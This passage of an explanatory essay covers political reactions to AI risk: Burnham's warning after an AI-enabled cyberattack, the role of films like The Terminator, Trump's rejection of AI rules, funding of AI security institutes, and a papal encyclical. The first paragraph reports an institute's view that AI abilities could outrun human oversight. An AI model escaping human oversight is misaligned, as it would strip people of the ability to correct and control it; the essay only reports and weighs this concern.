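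Burnham's evidence was uneven, though. He said that AI had enabled the cyberattack, but ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) adds that investigators did not yet know who was behind it. The attack was an ordinary crime or act of sabotage with better tools, and nobody suggested that an AI system had acted on its own. It is a reason to better protect government computers, which Burnham also promised to do, but it is weak evidence about whether humans will lose control of AI. On that question he relied on the institute, which believes that AI's abilities could outrun human oversight on the current course but told him this outcome was not certain.

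The announcement doesn't mention any film, but that proves little about whether films influenced it, as was also true of Reagan's directive on computer security. Officials now have an extra reason to leave out *The Terminator*, because opponents would call the whole subject science fiction. Burnham is also the right age to have grown up with these films. But a letter from his own experts largely explains what he did that week, and fiction would add little to that explanation.

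Trump has heard similar warnings and prefers the opposite remedy. At the United Nations in September, he said he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence". That month he also posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reported that Burnham proposed global rules at the United Nations a few hours after Trump spoke. American companies lead the field, and the White House fears that rules would help their Chinese rivals catch up. Britain has fewer companies to hold back and more to gain from hosting negotiations. It also spends more on its AI Security Institute. According to ABC News, the institute's American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget.

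Vance eventually got the guidance he had hoped for. In May 2026 Pope Leo published an encyclical, a formal letter on Catholic teaching, about the digital revolution, and Vance called it "profound" (*Vance hails Pope Leo's AI encyclical as 'profound'*, 2026). Some on the Catholic right were disappointed. According to a podcast from Lawfare, a law and national security site, they had wanted the pope to call for a "Butlerian jihad", the revolt against thinking machines in the backstory of Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels.
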